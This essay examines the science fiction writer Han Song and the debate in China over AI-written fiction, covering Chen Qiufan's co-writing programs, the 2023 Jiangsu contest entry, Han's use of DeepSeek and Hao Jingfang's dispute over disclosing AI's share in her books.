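# Han Song on AI-written fiction and the future of human authorship

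## Han Song and the arrival of machine-written fiction in China

Han Song (韩松), born in Chongqing in 1965, is a Chinese science fiction writer and a journalist at Xinhua, the state news agency. In speeches, essays and interviews, he has discussed whether artificial intelligence (AI) can write fiction and what that would leave for human authors. He has also written with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that came into wide use in early 2025. By then, other Chinese writers and engineers had been using machines to write stories for some years, and one of their programs imitated Han's prose.

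Han studied English and journalism at Wuhan University between 1984 and 1991, then edited and wrote for a state-owned news weekly, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Han Song*. The same entry dates his first notable success, the story "Gravestone of the Universe", to 1991, when a Taiwanese magazine printed it. A publisher's biography, Comma Press' *Han Song*, gives 1981, but Han was at most sixteen that year, so 1991 is much more likely. He has won the Galaxy Award, a leading Chinese science fiction prize, six times. Los Angeles Times' *Cultural Exchange* (2012) called him China's premier science fiction writer. In November 2024 he received a lifetime honour, the "Sci-Fi Master Achievement", according to Locus' *2024 Fishing Fortress Awards Winners* (2024). The critic Mingwei Song (2023) counted about a hundred published stories and eight major novels, with many more manuscripts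 unpublished. The last three novels, *Hospital* (2016), *Exorcism* (2017) and *Dead Souls* (2018), make up the Hospital trilogy, which Michael Berry has translated into English.

Han's day job requires him to observe much and say little, as PEN America's *Han Song* puts it, and fiction has long been his outlet. His stories include space travel and artificial minds, but he is less interested in the technology than in the people who have to live with it. In "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", an authoritarian state drugs its citizens so that they work harder and forget atrocities. In "The Passengers and the Creator", the entire population of China lives aboard a fleet of jumbo jets. Many of his books have run into trouble with censors or soon disappeared from Chinese shops.

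### How a large language model writes

The chatbots that now write fiction run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a short unit of text, in Chinese often a character or two). Engineers train these models on a great deal of text. The model receives each passage with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token the human author used would score a little higher. After enough passages, those numbers capture a good deal about grammar, idiom and how stories usually go.

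The model uses the same prediction to write. After the words "She opened the", it might give "door" a probability of 40 percent, "letter" 10 percent and "volcano" almost nothing. The software picks one word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, so a long story can drift away from its beginning. Engineers can also continue the training on a smaller, chosen collection, which they call fine-tuning. If that collection is one author's books, the model begins to imitate the author's style, moving towards the same vocabulary and sentence patterns.

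Chen Qiufan, a science fiction writer also known in English as Stanley Chen, who once worked at Google and Baidu, thinks the method makes prose more ordinary. In China Daily's *When literature meets AI* (2026), he calls AI "an extremely powerful engine of mediocrity". His complaint fits a model that always picks the most likely word. Most software instead samples from the candidate words, and users can raise the odds of rarer ones or ask for something odd. This certainly produces stranger sentences, but readers have to judge whether they are better, and Chen was one of the first writers in China to ask them to.

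### Chen Qiufan's program and "State of Trance"

In 2017 Chen had a commission for a book of stories about people and AI, and he decided to use a machine in the writing. He went to Wang Yonggang, an engineer and former Google colleague who then ran the AI institute of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Chen described the collaboration to the magazine China Newsweek, whose article appeared on NetEase as *这件事，“大概只有承认和不承认之分”* (2026) (roughly, "you either admit to it or you don't"). Wang handled the code, and Chen supplied more than a million characters of his own fiction. They named the program "Chen Qiufan 2.0".

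It used two older kinds of neural network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects patterns within short stretches of text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes text in order and updates a fixed-size summary at each step. Google researchers had just published the transformer, which compares each token directly with the others in view and is the design behind today's language models. But usable open-source versions were still scarce, and Chen and Wang assembled their program from code they found on technical forums.

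The output muddled grammatical person, the characters' identities and their relationships. The networks' limitations largely explain this. A CNN processes only a short stretch of text, so a name from three paragraphs back is out of its range, and in an LSTM's summary later words have largely overwritten that name. The training text, a million characters of Chen's work, was also tiny by later standards, and the program had to learn both Chinese and Chen's style from it. Chen told the South China Morning Post, in *Artificial intelligence is helping 11 science fiction authors write new stories*, that the prose sounded experimental and avant-garde but had neither coherence nor logic.

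Chen still found a use for the program. His story "State of Trance", published in 2018, follows a man who sets out to return a book to the Shanghai Library while human consciousness is falling apart. The program wrote some of the hero's hallucinations and ravings, and Chen marked those passages as machine-written. In RADII's *Author Stanley Chen on Collaborating with AI*, he explained that he had invented characters who talk like a machine imitating people, so that the nonsense would make sense in its setting. This worked for at least one reader. Uckelman, in *“State of Trance” by Chen Qiufan*, admired the story for being science fiction in its construction as well as its content. But we can learn little from the story about the program as a writer, because Chen used its text where incoherence suited the scene and wrote the rest himself. Also in 2018, Chen and Han took part in a seminar on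 AI and literature that Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce co-hosted.

### A ranking with a machine for a judge

"State of Trance" then finished first in a ranking of the best Chinese short stories of 2018, ahead of "Waiting for Moses" by Mo Yan, winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. The Sinan Literary Journal in Shanghai had asked a company run by Zou Zou, a former literary editor, to let its algorithm choose. The result was out by the spring of 2019.

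*Something not quite human about award-winning short story*, by Yao in Shanghai Daily, reported that the company loaded all the stories twenty literary journals had published in 2018 into the software, which charted each one's themes, key characters, pace and "dramatic index". Zou had built the tool to estimate how well novels, typically very long internet novels, would adapt to film or television. Mo Yan's story led until the last day, when "State of Trance" overtook it by 0.00001 points. Chen told RADII the margin was 0.001 percent, which is the same if the scale runs from zero to one.

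Chen was delighted by the idea that one AI had picked out the only other AI among thousands of entries, but Yao's reporting suggests that the story probably ranked well for its pace and drama. The algorithm scored those qualities, and they came from Chen. The program had written about 10 percent of the story, and Chen said there was "no way" it could produce a cohesive plot. Huang Dehai, the editor who commissioned the ranking, thought the software had favoured dramatic stories over mastery of language, and Zou admitted that some of its choices were quite badly written. A gap of one part in a hundred thousand on a scale designed for television adaptation is no evidence that either story is better. The ranking shows that "State of Trance" suited this tool, but not that a machine wrote well or can recognise good writing.

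Huang had commissioned it mainly to get writers arguing about why they write, and it had some effect on him, at least. He told Yao that he now caught himself making sentences more complicated because a robot could have written the simple version.

### The 2020 model and its imitation of Han

Three years after the first program, Chen had a much stronger one. Students at DeeCamp, an AI training camp run by Sinovation Ventures, developed it from a core model built by a research team under Song Yan, a specialist in language processing. China Newsweek's article compares its size to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The engineers first trained it on general text from the internet, then fine-tuned it on science fiction. The first stage gave the model a broad grounding in Chinese, removing one of the 2017 program's handicaps.

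Chen built a project called Co-Creation around it. Eleven authors, including the noir novelist Xiao Bai from outside science fiction, were to publish stories weekly through November and December 2020. Each author co-wrote with the model by typing a first sentence, letting the model add another sentence or a paragraph, and then taking over again. Chen said the model's paragraphs were far more coherent than before, mostly used pronouns correctly and could carry a simple plot. He rated them close to the human average, with an occasional line that caught his eye, such as one comparing Beijing to a black hole because nobody on its roads knows where the time has gone.

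The team also made style filters, settings that made the program write more like a particular author. One imitated Liu Cixin, author of *The Three-Body Problem*, and another imitated Han Song. So by 2020, well before Han's own reported work with DeepSeek, engineers had treated his style as something a program could learn.

Chen's verdict on the model is weak evidence of how well it imitated Han, because Chen organised the project and was judging the prose in general. A proper test of the filter would mix unlabelled passages by Han and by the model and ask readers who know his books to sort them. Even passing that test would show only that the model could reproduce his vocabulary, rhythm and favourite images. Han's reputation rests at least as much on premises like the airborne nation, and a filter that restyles sentences leaves the premise to the person who starts the story. Co-Creation has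 a similar weakness as evidence about quality. Professional authors started the stories and could steer them at every turn, so a good story might owe its merits to the model or to the author.

### The Jiangsu contest

The 2023 contest in Jiangsu province was closer to a blind test. Shen Yang, a professor in the journalism and AI schools at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used a chatbot to generate the entry, *The Land of Machine Memories*, including its title, illustrations and pen name. The story follows a neural engineer who loses all memory of her family and searches for it in a virtual world with an AI companion. It won a second prize in a youth competition for popular science and science fiction.

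Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) overstated the result by reporting it as second place. According to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024), the organisers awarded six special prizes, 14 first prizes, 18 second prizes and 27 third prizes from nearly 200 entries. Twenty stories therefore won a higher prize than Shen's, and 17 others also won second prize. Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* (2023) concluded that about one entry in five did as well or better. The contest was meant for beginners aged 14 to 45, most of them college students, and its rules did not forbid AI.

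Fu Changyi, who directs the organising association's science fiction committee, had invited Shen to enter and kept the story's origin from the judges. He called it "a bit like an experiment". Three of the six judges voted for the story, which was enough for a second prize; a special prize required five votes. One judge recognised the text as machine-written and voted against it, finding that it lacked emotion. Some Chinese press reports list Fu himself among the judges, and if he was one of the six, only five judges read the story without knowing its origin beforehand.

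The judges who spoke afterwards disagreed about the story. Wang Yanzhong, a novelist who had not suspected that a machine wrote it, found it outstanding by the standard of beginners' work and was struck by how much knowledge it contained. Suo Hefu, also a novelist, thought it disjointed and weak as literature, but he gave it 72 points and some of the human entries 27. Fu thought it opened well enough but developed poorly and would not have met the usual standard for publication. Together, these judgements suggest only that a chatbot of 2023, with a practised user, could outdo many amateurs and pass for human with most of a small panel. No professional author's work was among the entries, so the vote doesn't show how the story compares with a book by Chen or Han.

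It is also hard to say how much of the result belonged to the chatbot. Shen went through 66 rounds of dialogue over about three hours. Because the program could handle only a limited length of text at a time, he had it produce an outline first and then worked paragraph by paragraph. He had it rewrite the ending repeatedly until a passage about emotion and emptiness impressed him. When he asked for a paragraph in the style of Franz Kafka, the program took the request very literally and wrote that the heroine stood there "like a character in Kafka's works". Language Log calculated that the draft came to only about 600 characters per prompt and took this as a sign that the system needed a lot of help. Shen then cut the draft from 43,061 characters to 5,915 for the entry, so the judges saw only about a seventh of what the program had produced.

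## What Han has said in debates, speeches and essays

In 2018 the China Writers Association, the official national body for authors, and the XiaoIce team held a large seminar on AI and literature. Scientists, engineers, writers and critics attended, with Chen and Han representing science fiction. The agenda included whether AI would one day replace human writers and whether it would write better than they do. As Chen remembered it in China Newsweek's August 2026 article, Li Jingze and other literary writers stood firmly on the human side, and only a few science fiction writers, including him and Han, sided with AI.

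This is the earliest report of Han taking a position on machine authorship, and it rests on Chen's memory alone. Chen has championed co-writing ever since, which gives him some reason to remember Han as an ally. He doesn't quote Han or describe his argument, and Han's own words from the seminar don't seem to have been published.

It is also unclear what siding with AI meant. Both questions were about what would happen, and a writer could expect machines to win without welcoming it. One forecast could also be right and the other wrong. Machines might write better than people while readers still preferred human authors, or they might take over cheap commercial fiction without ever writing well. Among established authors defending their profession, even a willingness to work with the software could have looked like taking its side.

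Chen's other statements are consistent with mild support for AI. At sixteen he published a story in which aliens conquer the Earth by giving people technology until they let it think and speak for them, so he was aware of the danger. After "State of Trance" topped the ranking, he concluded that AI should strengthen human writers and not replace them. In November 2026 he told the Russian news agency Sputnik that AI might become a great science fiction writer one day, but not in the next ten years. If those views put Chen on AI's side, Han could have taken the same side and still thought human authors safe for decades, but he could equally have held a much stronger view.

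The software of the time was weak evidence for either side. Chen's own program still wrote muddled prose, so anyone who backed AI in 2018 was extrapolating a long way. Science fiction writers extrapolate as part of their work, which may explain the split in the room better than any disagreement about literature.

### Reality overtakes science fiction

Han's published words from the following years concern a different threat to his genre. He thinks reality has begun to outdo science fiction, and he thought so long before chatbots could write a story. On 18 January 2011, over a meal in Beijing, he told Mark Harrison, an Australian scholar who studied China's possible futures, that Chinese reality was more like science fiction than science fiction itself. Harrison agreed and suggested that the world now needed the word "Sino-topia" in addition to utopia and dystopia.

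Han recounts the conversation in his essay *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* (2022) (roughly, "'Sino-topia' at a new starting point"), published in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century. The issue is dated December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Han must have written most of the essay about a year earlier. He mentions as current news the film *Dune* showing in China, power cuts, and two live-streamers who sold some 18 billion yuan of goods in one night, all from October 2021. He also describes Chengdu as bidding for the World Science Fiction Convention, a bid it won in December 2021.

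Han's evidence for "Sino-topia" is the pace of change in China. Within a decade, the state went from strictly limiting births to encouraging third children. It also landed a probe on the far side of the Moon and sent a woman to its space station, as if the stories of the 1950s were coming true. He credits the Communist Party with the rise of Chinese science fiction, partly for personal reasons. He remembers hunger in childhood and asks why people who cannot eat their fill would imagine the future.

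He then asks how science fiction, if it is a kind of realist literature, will express the changes still to come. He worries that it might lose its vitality as society ages, fall silent in a real war, or sink into seemingly profound but shallow metaverse games about robots and monsters. These worries are about what people will do with the genre, and he does not mention AI. The closest he comes to discussing machine-made text is a mention of Zhang Ran's story "Ether", in which simple technology replaces every sensitive word so that the world seems normal and wonderful. He offers this story about censorship as one possible picture of China.

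He returned to the theme in a January 2022 speech at an event on technology and social good held by the internet company Tencent. The newsletter Pekingnology later published a full English translation, *Reality has become increasingly science fiction-like*. Han said that sometimes "things that should happen tomorrow are happening tonight". His examples of reality resembling science fiction were hotel robots that soothe guests, a pandemic in which everyone counted as a potential patient, and a herd of elephants that more than a billion people could watch by drone. He recalled that in *Hospital* he had turned the entire world into a hospital.

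However, he told the audience that science fiction's predictions often come true late and that some had not come true at all. Nobody was travelling freely around the solar system, he said, and "a world full of intelligent robots remains far off". He advised caution about dreams that people proclaim loudly. ChatGPT appeared ten months later, so the speech is a poor guide to how close he thought capable AI was after that.

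Chen has reached much the same view from his own work. In China Newsweek's article he calls himself and his colleagues realist writers, because something he has just put into a novel may exist a month later. This is a different problem from displacement by AI, because a novelist's inventions would lose some of their novelty by coming true too soon even if machines couldn't write fiction.

### Technology as a form of life

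At the Tencent event, Han discussed AI only as one technology among many. He said science fiction had predicted it, along with mobile phones and self-driving cars. He counted machines billions of times faster than the human brain among the man-made wonders of the age. He also warned that hackers could take over smart cars, and that medical equipment and drones would bring similar trouble. As machines and people grew more like each other, he said, everyone would need to stay humble and alert.

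Near the end of the speech, Han said he suspected that the future itself had become an independent form of life, invading the present at its own speed. He said technology was becoming another such life form, "breaking free from human manipulation" and gaining the ability to evolve by itself. He gave no mechanism or date, and the speech is so full of images that it is hard to know how literally he meant this. He concluded that human survival could depend on "mutual benevolence" between technology and the future, which suited Tencent's theme of technology for good.

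Liu Cixin has described a similar loss of control more plainly. In a panel discussion of March 2026, printed in the journal Science Writing Review as *现实的引力与想象的边界* (roughly, "The pull of reality and the limits of imagination"), he predicted an observable sequence. People would first hand over repetitive and unimportant work, then AI would move gradually into important decisions, and it might end up doing most of what humans do.

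Neither man was talking about novels, and Han did not go on to say that a technology that evolves on its own might learn to write them. He said in the speech that "you could be replaced, disappear, or evaporate at any moment" while discussing *The Three-Body Problem* and the fragility of everything, and his next example was a virus that changes human habits. Quoted alone, the line looks like a warning to authors. Han does not appear to have commented publicly on the Jiangsu contest or on any other writing contest with an AI entry.

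### What Han thinks fiction is for

Han spends much more of the speech on the purpose of science fiction. He describes the genre as a mixture of logic, imagination and feeling that reaches people through novels and films rather than formulas, and adds that artists are often "mad". He says people turned to science fiction in the nineteenth century because industry and science had made them anxious about their fate. In his view, it gives them new concepts to think with, and he proposes that society run two laboratories, one for technology and one for ideas.

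Science fiction also builds worlds. Han counted four kinds so far, which free people from the usual limits of time, space, physical existence and the mind. He asked whether anyone could create a fifth and said there were no answers or clues. He argued that this kind of imagination has practical value because people used to learn how to act from histories, but now the future shapes the present too. Writers therefore keep asking "what if" and following the answer to its extreme.

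He has given a more private reason for his own writing. Looking at reality worries him, he told a magazine, and the worry gets worse if he cannot write it down. He traced his novel *Red Star over America* to a visit to the World Trade Center in New York in 1996, when he felt that the place could not last. These remarks appear in a Chinese profile of him that survives online in a rough machine translation as *Let reality shine through science fiction* (2019), so the exact wording is unreliable, but the sense is clear enough. In the same profile, Wu Yan, a fellow science fiction writer, says that Han works mainly by intuition.

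Cigarini (2018), in *Science Fiction and the Avant-Garde Spirit*, introduces Han as a writer who draws on his daily experience as a journalist for dark and experimental fiction.

### Imagination, experience and the argument from data

Han says in the speech and the essay that people need imagination and independent thought, and that worry is something that makes him write. He does not claim in either that these are beyond a machine. A defence of human authorship based on these remarks would have to add that claim, and would depend mostly on it.

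Han argues that imagination matters more than knowledge because technology is changing the world so quickly that knowledge of the past is no longer a sufficient guide, and people need to conceive of things that do not yet exist. He concludes that adults should cultivate curiosity and a playful mind in children. He had visited schools in cities and in the countryside and found a gap between their pupils in dreams as well as in knowledge. His argument is about education. It implies that novelists are safe from AI only if machines cannot imagine, and that is hard for Han to insist on because he suspects that technology can evolve by itself.

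At a Beijing forum in December 2024, Liu said that AI might produce strong writing within five to ten years, according to Xinhua's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025). He added that authors of his age could be the last whose work was undoubtedly human, since later authors would need to prove that theirs was and might struggle to do so. When an interviewer asked him a few months later whether DeepSeek could replace science fiction writers, he thought it unlikely for now but theoretically possible in ten or twenty years, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025).

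The natural argument for a forecast like Liu's is that memory and experience are also data. A novelist takes in books, conversations and events and makes something new out of them, and a language model does something comparable with text. If imagination is no more than this, novelists are ahead because they have richer material or use it better, and engineers can work on both. Han's visits to schools somewhat support this argument. If city children dream more boldly because they have seen and read more, then imagination depends heavily on what a person takes in.

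One reply to this comes from Ji Shaoting, who organised the Beijing forum. She told Xinhua that AI mostly rearranges existing texts without thinking and is no match for people at creating new ideas. But human writers also rearrange what they have read, so her objection depends on being able to tell a new idea from a rearrangement. Han's question about a fifth kind of world could serve as a test. If a model proposed one that he and other writers accepted as new, it would be hard to keep saying that machines only rearrange. Ji was also judging models that are now two years old.

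Han could draw a better reply from his working life, although he has not done so. Even if experience is data in principle, a model may not have that data. It could easily have been trained on Xinhua's published reports, but not on what a reporter saw and left out, unless someone wrote it down elsewhere. Han may have left out a great deal, given how discreet his job requires him to be. This gives him an advantage over a chatbot, but only because he has material that it lacks, and the advantage would shrink as soon as he typed his notes into the program.

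Worry is harder to treat as data. Han says he has to write because reality troubles him and leaving the trouble unwritten makes it worse. A model could learn from everything ever written about dread and produce a convincing account of it, but that would not show that it had any dread to relieve. So the argument from data can explain where a story's contents come from, but not why anyone needed to write it. Readers see only the contents, though, and a strong need to write has never guaranteed a good book. The Jiangsu story won its prize although no one had needed to write it for relief.

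### Friction and intention

Chen's recent objections to AI prose are closer to Han's views. "AI-generated text is too smooth, like glass that leaves no fingerprints," he says in Li (2026), *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer*, published in Global Times after that year's Galaxy Awards. He considers human experience rough and imperfect, and says "good literature needs friction". He ran into the problem in early 2025 while planning a story called "The Magic Brush". He gave an AI system his idea several times and asked for an outline, but the directions it proposed were rather conventional. China Newsweek's heading for the episode is a remark about deliberately avoiding the directions the AI lists. Xinhua's report repeats a related complaint from the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang, that language models average or emulate choices writers have already made.

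Han can use this argument more easily than most writers because he associates art with madness and science fiction with extreme possibilities, and a system that favours likely continuations will tend to avoid both. But the smoothness of AI prose could be temporary, since it comes partly from how companies train chatbots and how people prompt them. Engineers had already tried to imitate Han's style in 2020. Anyone who sided with AI in 2018 presumably expected such faults to disappear.

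Roughness is also easy to produce, and Chen's 2017 program produced plenty of it. But roughness helps only when a writer has a reason for it, and in "State of Trance" the reason was Chen's. Chen's point about smoothness therefore depends on his argument about intention.

Chen told Sputnik that AI currently has no intentions of its own and cannot begin any task without an instruction. On this view, a model may produce a story but never wants to tell one. This is the strongest part of Han's position. He has described in some detail where his intention comes from, and for *Red Star over America* he can name the building it came from. Liu's forecast does not answer this point, because a program could write superbly in ten years and still need an instruction to begin.

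The argument protects less than it seems to, because a person can supply the intention and leave the sentences to the machine, as Shen Yang did for the Jiangsu contest. Someone could even tell a program to write a story every morning, and it would then start each one without further prompting. Chen gives AI systems the role of philosopher or scientist and talks with them at length while he works. He told Sputnik that it was an open legal and ethical question whether a machine's story belongs to the machine, to the people whose writing it learned from, or perhaps to its engineers. He said it might be a collective work or the work of a non-human author.

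Whether AI could do Han's writing for him depends on how writing relieves his worry. If the relief comes from finding the words himself, a chatbot's draft would be no use to him, however good it was. If he only needs the story to exist, a machine could do much of the work. His remarks in the 2019 profile are consistent with both explanations.

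## Writing with DeepSeek and the question of displacement

Han told Vivian Wang of The New York Times that he had started using DeepSeek to help with his stories after being diagnosed with dementia. At first it dispirited him, because it sometimes produced better stories than he did. By the time Wang's article, "A Science Fiction Writer Wrestles With China's Rise, and His Own Decline", came out in May 2025, he had come to see the chatbot as merely a tool.

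If Chen remembers the 2018 seminar correctly, Han had supported AI for years, but he was still upset when a machine wrote better than he did. His admission deserves some weight because an author of his standing has little to gain from telling a newspaper that a chatbot's stories are better than his. The Jiangsu entry, by comparison, competed mostly against students' work.

But Han was the only judge, and he knew which stories were DeepSeek's. Writers can be hard on their own drafts and too easily impressed by a fluent page that took them no effort. If he gave DeepSeek a premise as odd as a nation living on jumbo jets, part of what he admired in the story was his own, and the chatbot deserves less credit than if he had asked only for a story in his manner.

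### What the word "tool" settles

If Han started using DeepSeek when most people in China did, in early 2025, he changed his mind within about four months. He may have read more of its stories and noticed the same tricks in all of them, found that the good ones depended on his instructions, or stopped treating the program as a rival. Only the first explanation would mean he now thinks less of its writing.

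Han can consistently believe that DeepSeek is a tool and that some of its stories are better than his, because tools are often better than their users at the job they do. In the Yangcheng Evening News interview *专访郝景芳* (2026; roughly, "An interview with Hao Jingfang"), Hao Jingfang, who won a Hugo Award in 2016 for her story "Folding Beijing", compares writing with AI to driving instead of walking. A car is much faster than its driver, but the driver decides where it goes. If Han chooses the premise, throws out the drafts he dislikes and decides when a story is finished, then DeepSeek is his tool, however good its sentences are.

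In an April 2025 article for Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2025), Chen wrote that working with a model was a new way of creating, more than simply borrowing a tool. He sometimes had models play different characters and talk to each other, to see where a story might go. In an essay for Science Writing Review the same year, he described language models as turning from tools into collaborators.

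The disagreement may be mostly about how much each man leaves to the program. A model that suggests a name for a spaceship is clearly a tool, but one that writes a whole story makes thousands of small choices that nobody specified. DeepSeek must have written nearly whole stories for Han to compare them with his own. His description of it as a tool fits best if he used those stories as raw material for writing something else.

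AI could displace novelists by writing better than they do, taking their income, or removing their reasons to write. Han's first reaction was about quality, and his low spirits suggest that DeepSeek also affected his reasons for writing. Calling DeepSeek a tool does not directly address either concern and is irrelevant to income.

### Whose prose is better

Liu Cixin reportedly tried DeepSeek too and found its prose smoother than his own. This need not have troubled him much, since he is better known for his ideas than for his sentences, and Chen objects to AI prose because it is too smooth. Liu had once agreed that such programs only recombine data and lack emotion and experience, but by March 2025 he thought the gap between human and machine cognition was smaller than people supposed, according to Global Times. He said writers should "stop comforting ourselves", and he has forecast that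 AI might replace them in ten or twenty years.

Chen's story "The Magic Brush" dramatises that objection. A blocked writer turns to an AI tool and discovers that every sentence it offers is the most reasonable one, which is what literature has to avoid. Chen had a similar struggle writing the story. According to China Daily, he and DeepSeek took turns writing sentences in the autumn of 2025, and he deliberately went the other way whenever it suggested a direction. If China Newsweek is right about the outlines he requested early that year, he had already planned it that winter.

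Chen came to regard AI as a mirror that shows him his own habits so that he can avoid them. This is a clever use of a model, but it doesn't show how well DeepSeek writes, because Chen had decided to reject its suggestions whatever they were. It also works only if the model's first idea is the obvious one. A user can ask a model to list the obvious continuations and then avoid them all, and if it does this well, it can apply Chen's method without him.

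These judgements also concern old models. *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏* (roughly, "A core DeepSeek engineer's long essay goes viral"), by Long Yue, notes that DeepSeek released version 4.1 in September 2026. The engineer, Liu Shengyu, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast. He said that within a year AI had gone from looking up documents for him to optimising kernels by itself, and he expected it to match him in another six to twelve months. Fiction may not have improved at the same rate, because it has no objective measure of quality comparable to a kernel's speed. Still, if a model from early 2025 sometimes outdid Han, its successors probably do so at least as often.

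Chen has used newer models and remains unconvinced. In November 2026, he told Sputnik that AI would not become a great science fiction writer within ten years. That is a higher standard than Han's, because a program could occasionally write a better story than one of Han's without producing anything like his body of work. In December, the headline of 中新网's *作家陈楸帆：好的故事很难由AI写出来* (2026) gave Chen's view that AI can hardly write a good story. Han's experience suggests that AI can meet this lower standard.

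### Hao Jingfang's half

Hao has handed more of her writing to AI than Han has, and saying so caused much more controversy. In an interview that appeared on 3 June 2026, she said that AI now wrote as much as half of her new book in *Galaxy Academy*, a children's science fiction series. She added that her editors kept praising how well she had written this year and that readers couldn't tell which parts were AI's. By 14 June the story was trending on the social network Weibo. Sixth Tone's *Famed Chinese Sci-Fi Writer Sparks Debate Over AI-Written Books* traced the dispute to the last two of the five volumes and reported that the original interview had since disappeared. One Weibo user objected that Hao was proud of fooling readers while AI was gradually replacing creators, but another was glad that she had at least admitted using it.

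Hao replied on 16 June in a China Newsweek interview, *新书一半内容不是自己写的？作家回应* (2026; roughly, "Half the new book not her own? The writer responds"). She said people had misunderstood the figure. She divides writing a novel into ten stages, from the central idea to the final revision, and each stage into three steps. Across those thirty steps, AI contributed about half the work. It suggested props for the hero, found scientific material for the setting, and offered ten or twenty plot ideas when she ran short. It also wrote sample paragraphs in her style, which she used as drafts. She insisted she had written every line herself.

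Hao's explanation is plausible for the props and the research, but it fits her first interview less well. Readers would have little reason to work out which parts AI wrote if it had only looked things up. The sample paragraphs are the difficult case, because retyping and improving a paragraph that the system drafted could count as either writing or editing. Hao had also fed her earlier books and characters into the system so that it would follow her style, much as engineers did with Han's prose in 2020.

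Her figures support this but don't prove it. She told the Yangcheng Evening News in October that a volume of 50,000 to 60,000 characters now took her about three weeks, and that the literary part took about a fifth of her time. A fifth of three weeks is roughly four days, which is very little for that much prose unless drafts already exist. If she meant a fifth of the more than two months she used to spend on a book, the literary part took nearly two weeks, which is much less remarkable.

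She writes all the plot that runs through dialogue herself, because AI is too direct and makes characters say what they ultimately want. Two people in a quarrel may both long to make up, she said, and still say things that hurt. She also makes every decision that needs judgement herself, and compares AI to a vegetable market where the cook must still choose the dish. Newer models may well learn to write a convincing quarrel, but someone would still have to choose between the versions.

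### Telling the reader

Chen saw the dispute as mainly about whether writers tell readers which parts of a work an AI system wrote. He told China Newsweek that writers have an unspoken contract with their readers, and that those who write for the young have a duty to disclose their use of AI from the start. When he first used AI, he set its passages in a different typeface and added footnotes to name the model and explain how heavily he had edited the text. He believes that most writers his age or younger now use AI and differ only in whether they admit it.

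Hao had broken no rule, because China does not require books to disclose AI involvement, Sixth Tone reported, and only online literature platforms have restricted AI-generated text. Asked why the books carried no note, she told China Newsweek that no law had required one. She offered to have her editor add a note saying that AI had taken part in the writing, and promised to label future books. By October she was calling labels harmless but useless, because AI-made dramas draw large audiences even though they are labeled.

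That is a good reason to think labels won't ruin sales, but it also weakens the case for leaving them off. Viewers of a labelled drama know what they are choosing, but parents who bought *Galaxy Academy* before June did not, and some readers said they felt deceived. Hao would rather people argue about quality, and she wants to run a blind test in which readers choose between works written with and without AI. The test could show that AI-assisted books are good, but it would not settle whether readers are entitled to know how a writer made them.

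AI's contribution is also hard to label. Chen could mark passages in "State of Trance" because his program's sentences stayed separate from his own, but in Hao's method AI can influence a scene without leaving a sentence in it. A percentage doesn't solve this, as Hao's "half" showed. A pledge for creators drafted by Chen's friend Yang Zhiping handles it better. Signatories promise to say at which stages AI helped, and the pledge treats concealment as the only wrong in working with AI. Han told a newspaper about DeepSeek a year before the row over Hao. If he publishes any of the stories, a note saying where AI helped would tell readers far more than the word "tool" does.

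### Who gets paid

Hao's working method suggests how AI could cost writers their income without replacing them directly. She finishes a volume in three weeks instead of more than two months, so she could produce about three books in the time one used to take. If publishers want the same number of children's books, they need fewer authors, and the ones they drop would lose their work to Hao.

Liu imagines a more direct way for AI to displace writers. Readers would tell an AI system what they like, receive a novel made to order without going through a publisher, and ask for another version if they were dissatisfied. The novel wouldn't have to be better than Liu's to take readers from him, because it would suit each reader's taste.

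Sales figures do not yet show such a loss. Science fiction reading in China brought in 3.51 billion yuan in 2024, according to Global Times. *中国科幻产业走向“生态出海”* (2026; roughly, "China's science fiction industry goes abroad as an ecosystem"), in the same newspaper's Chinese edition, put the 2025 total at 5.19 billion. The newspaper described the growth as steady, but this is a rise of nearly half, so the two reports may have counted different things. Neither figure shows how much authors received. The business is also moving from print to digital reading, where large amounts of cheap machine-written text would be easiest to sell.

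Han is a poor example of this kind of loss. Xinhua has paid him a salary for most of his career, and censorship has probably kept more of his books from Chinese readers than chatbots will. A publisher that wants a new Han Song novel still needs Han, because his name is part of what it sells. A beginner has no such protection, and an editor who only wants a competent dark story about a hospital could soon get one from a program.

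### Reasons to go on

At the Beijing International Book Fair in June 2025, the spy novelist Mai Jia said he would keep writing even if AI outwrote him, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Even if AI out-writes me, I'll keep writing*. Liu holds a similar view. In the March 2025 remarks reported by Global Times, he said that a writer's greatest joy lies in independent, personal creation, and that he would probably not use DeepSeek for now. He was less firm at the Beijing forum in December 2024, where he said he couldn't be sure of refusing AI's help once it wrote well, according to China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing*. But if the joy lies in working alone, improvements in AI writing give him no more reason to accept its help.

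Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, wrote that the work he enjoyed and was good at had once been roughly what the industry needed, but that the industry now needed something else. He expected to stay employed but to spend his days directing AI systems instead of writing kernels by hand, which he loved. He thought hand-written code might survive as a pastime, as javelin throwing outlived its use in hunting.

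Fiction is better placed to survive as a pastime, because people have always written it without pay. But most novelists want readers as well as the pleasure of writing, and a pastime doesn't guarantee readers. Han's case is different because he writes partly to relieve his worry. A better story from DeepSeek doesn't affect that worry unless it happens to be about the same thing. It can hurt his pride, and apparently did for a while. His later view makes sense if he still had something of his own to write and had found a program that could help him write it.
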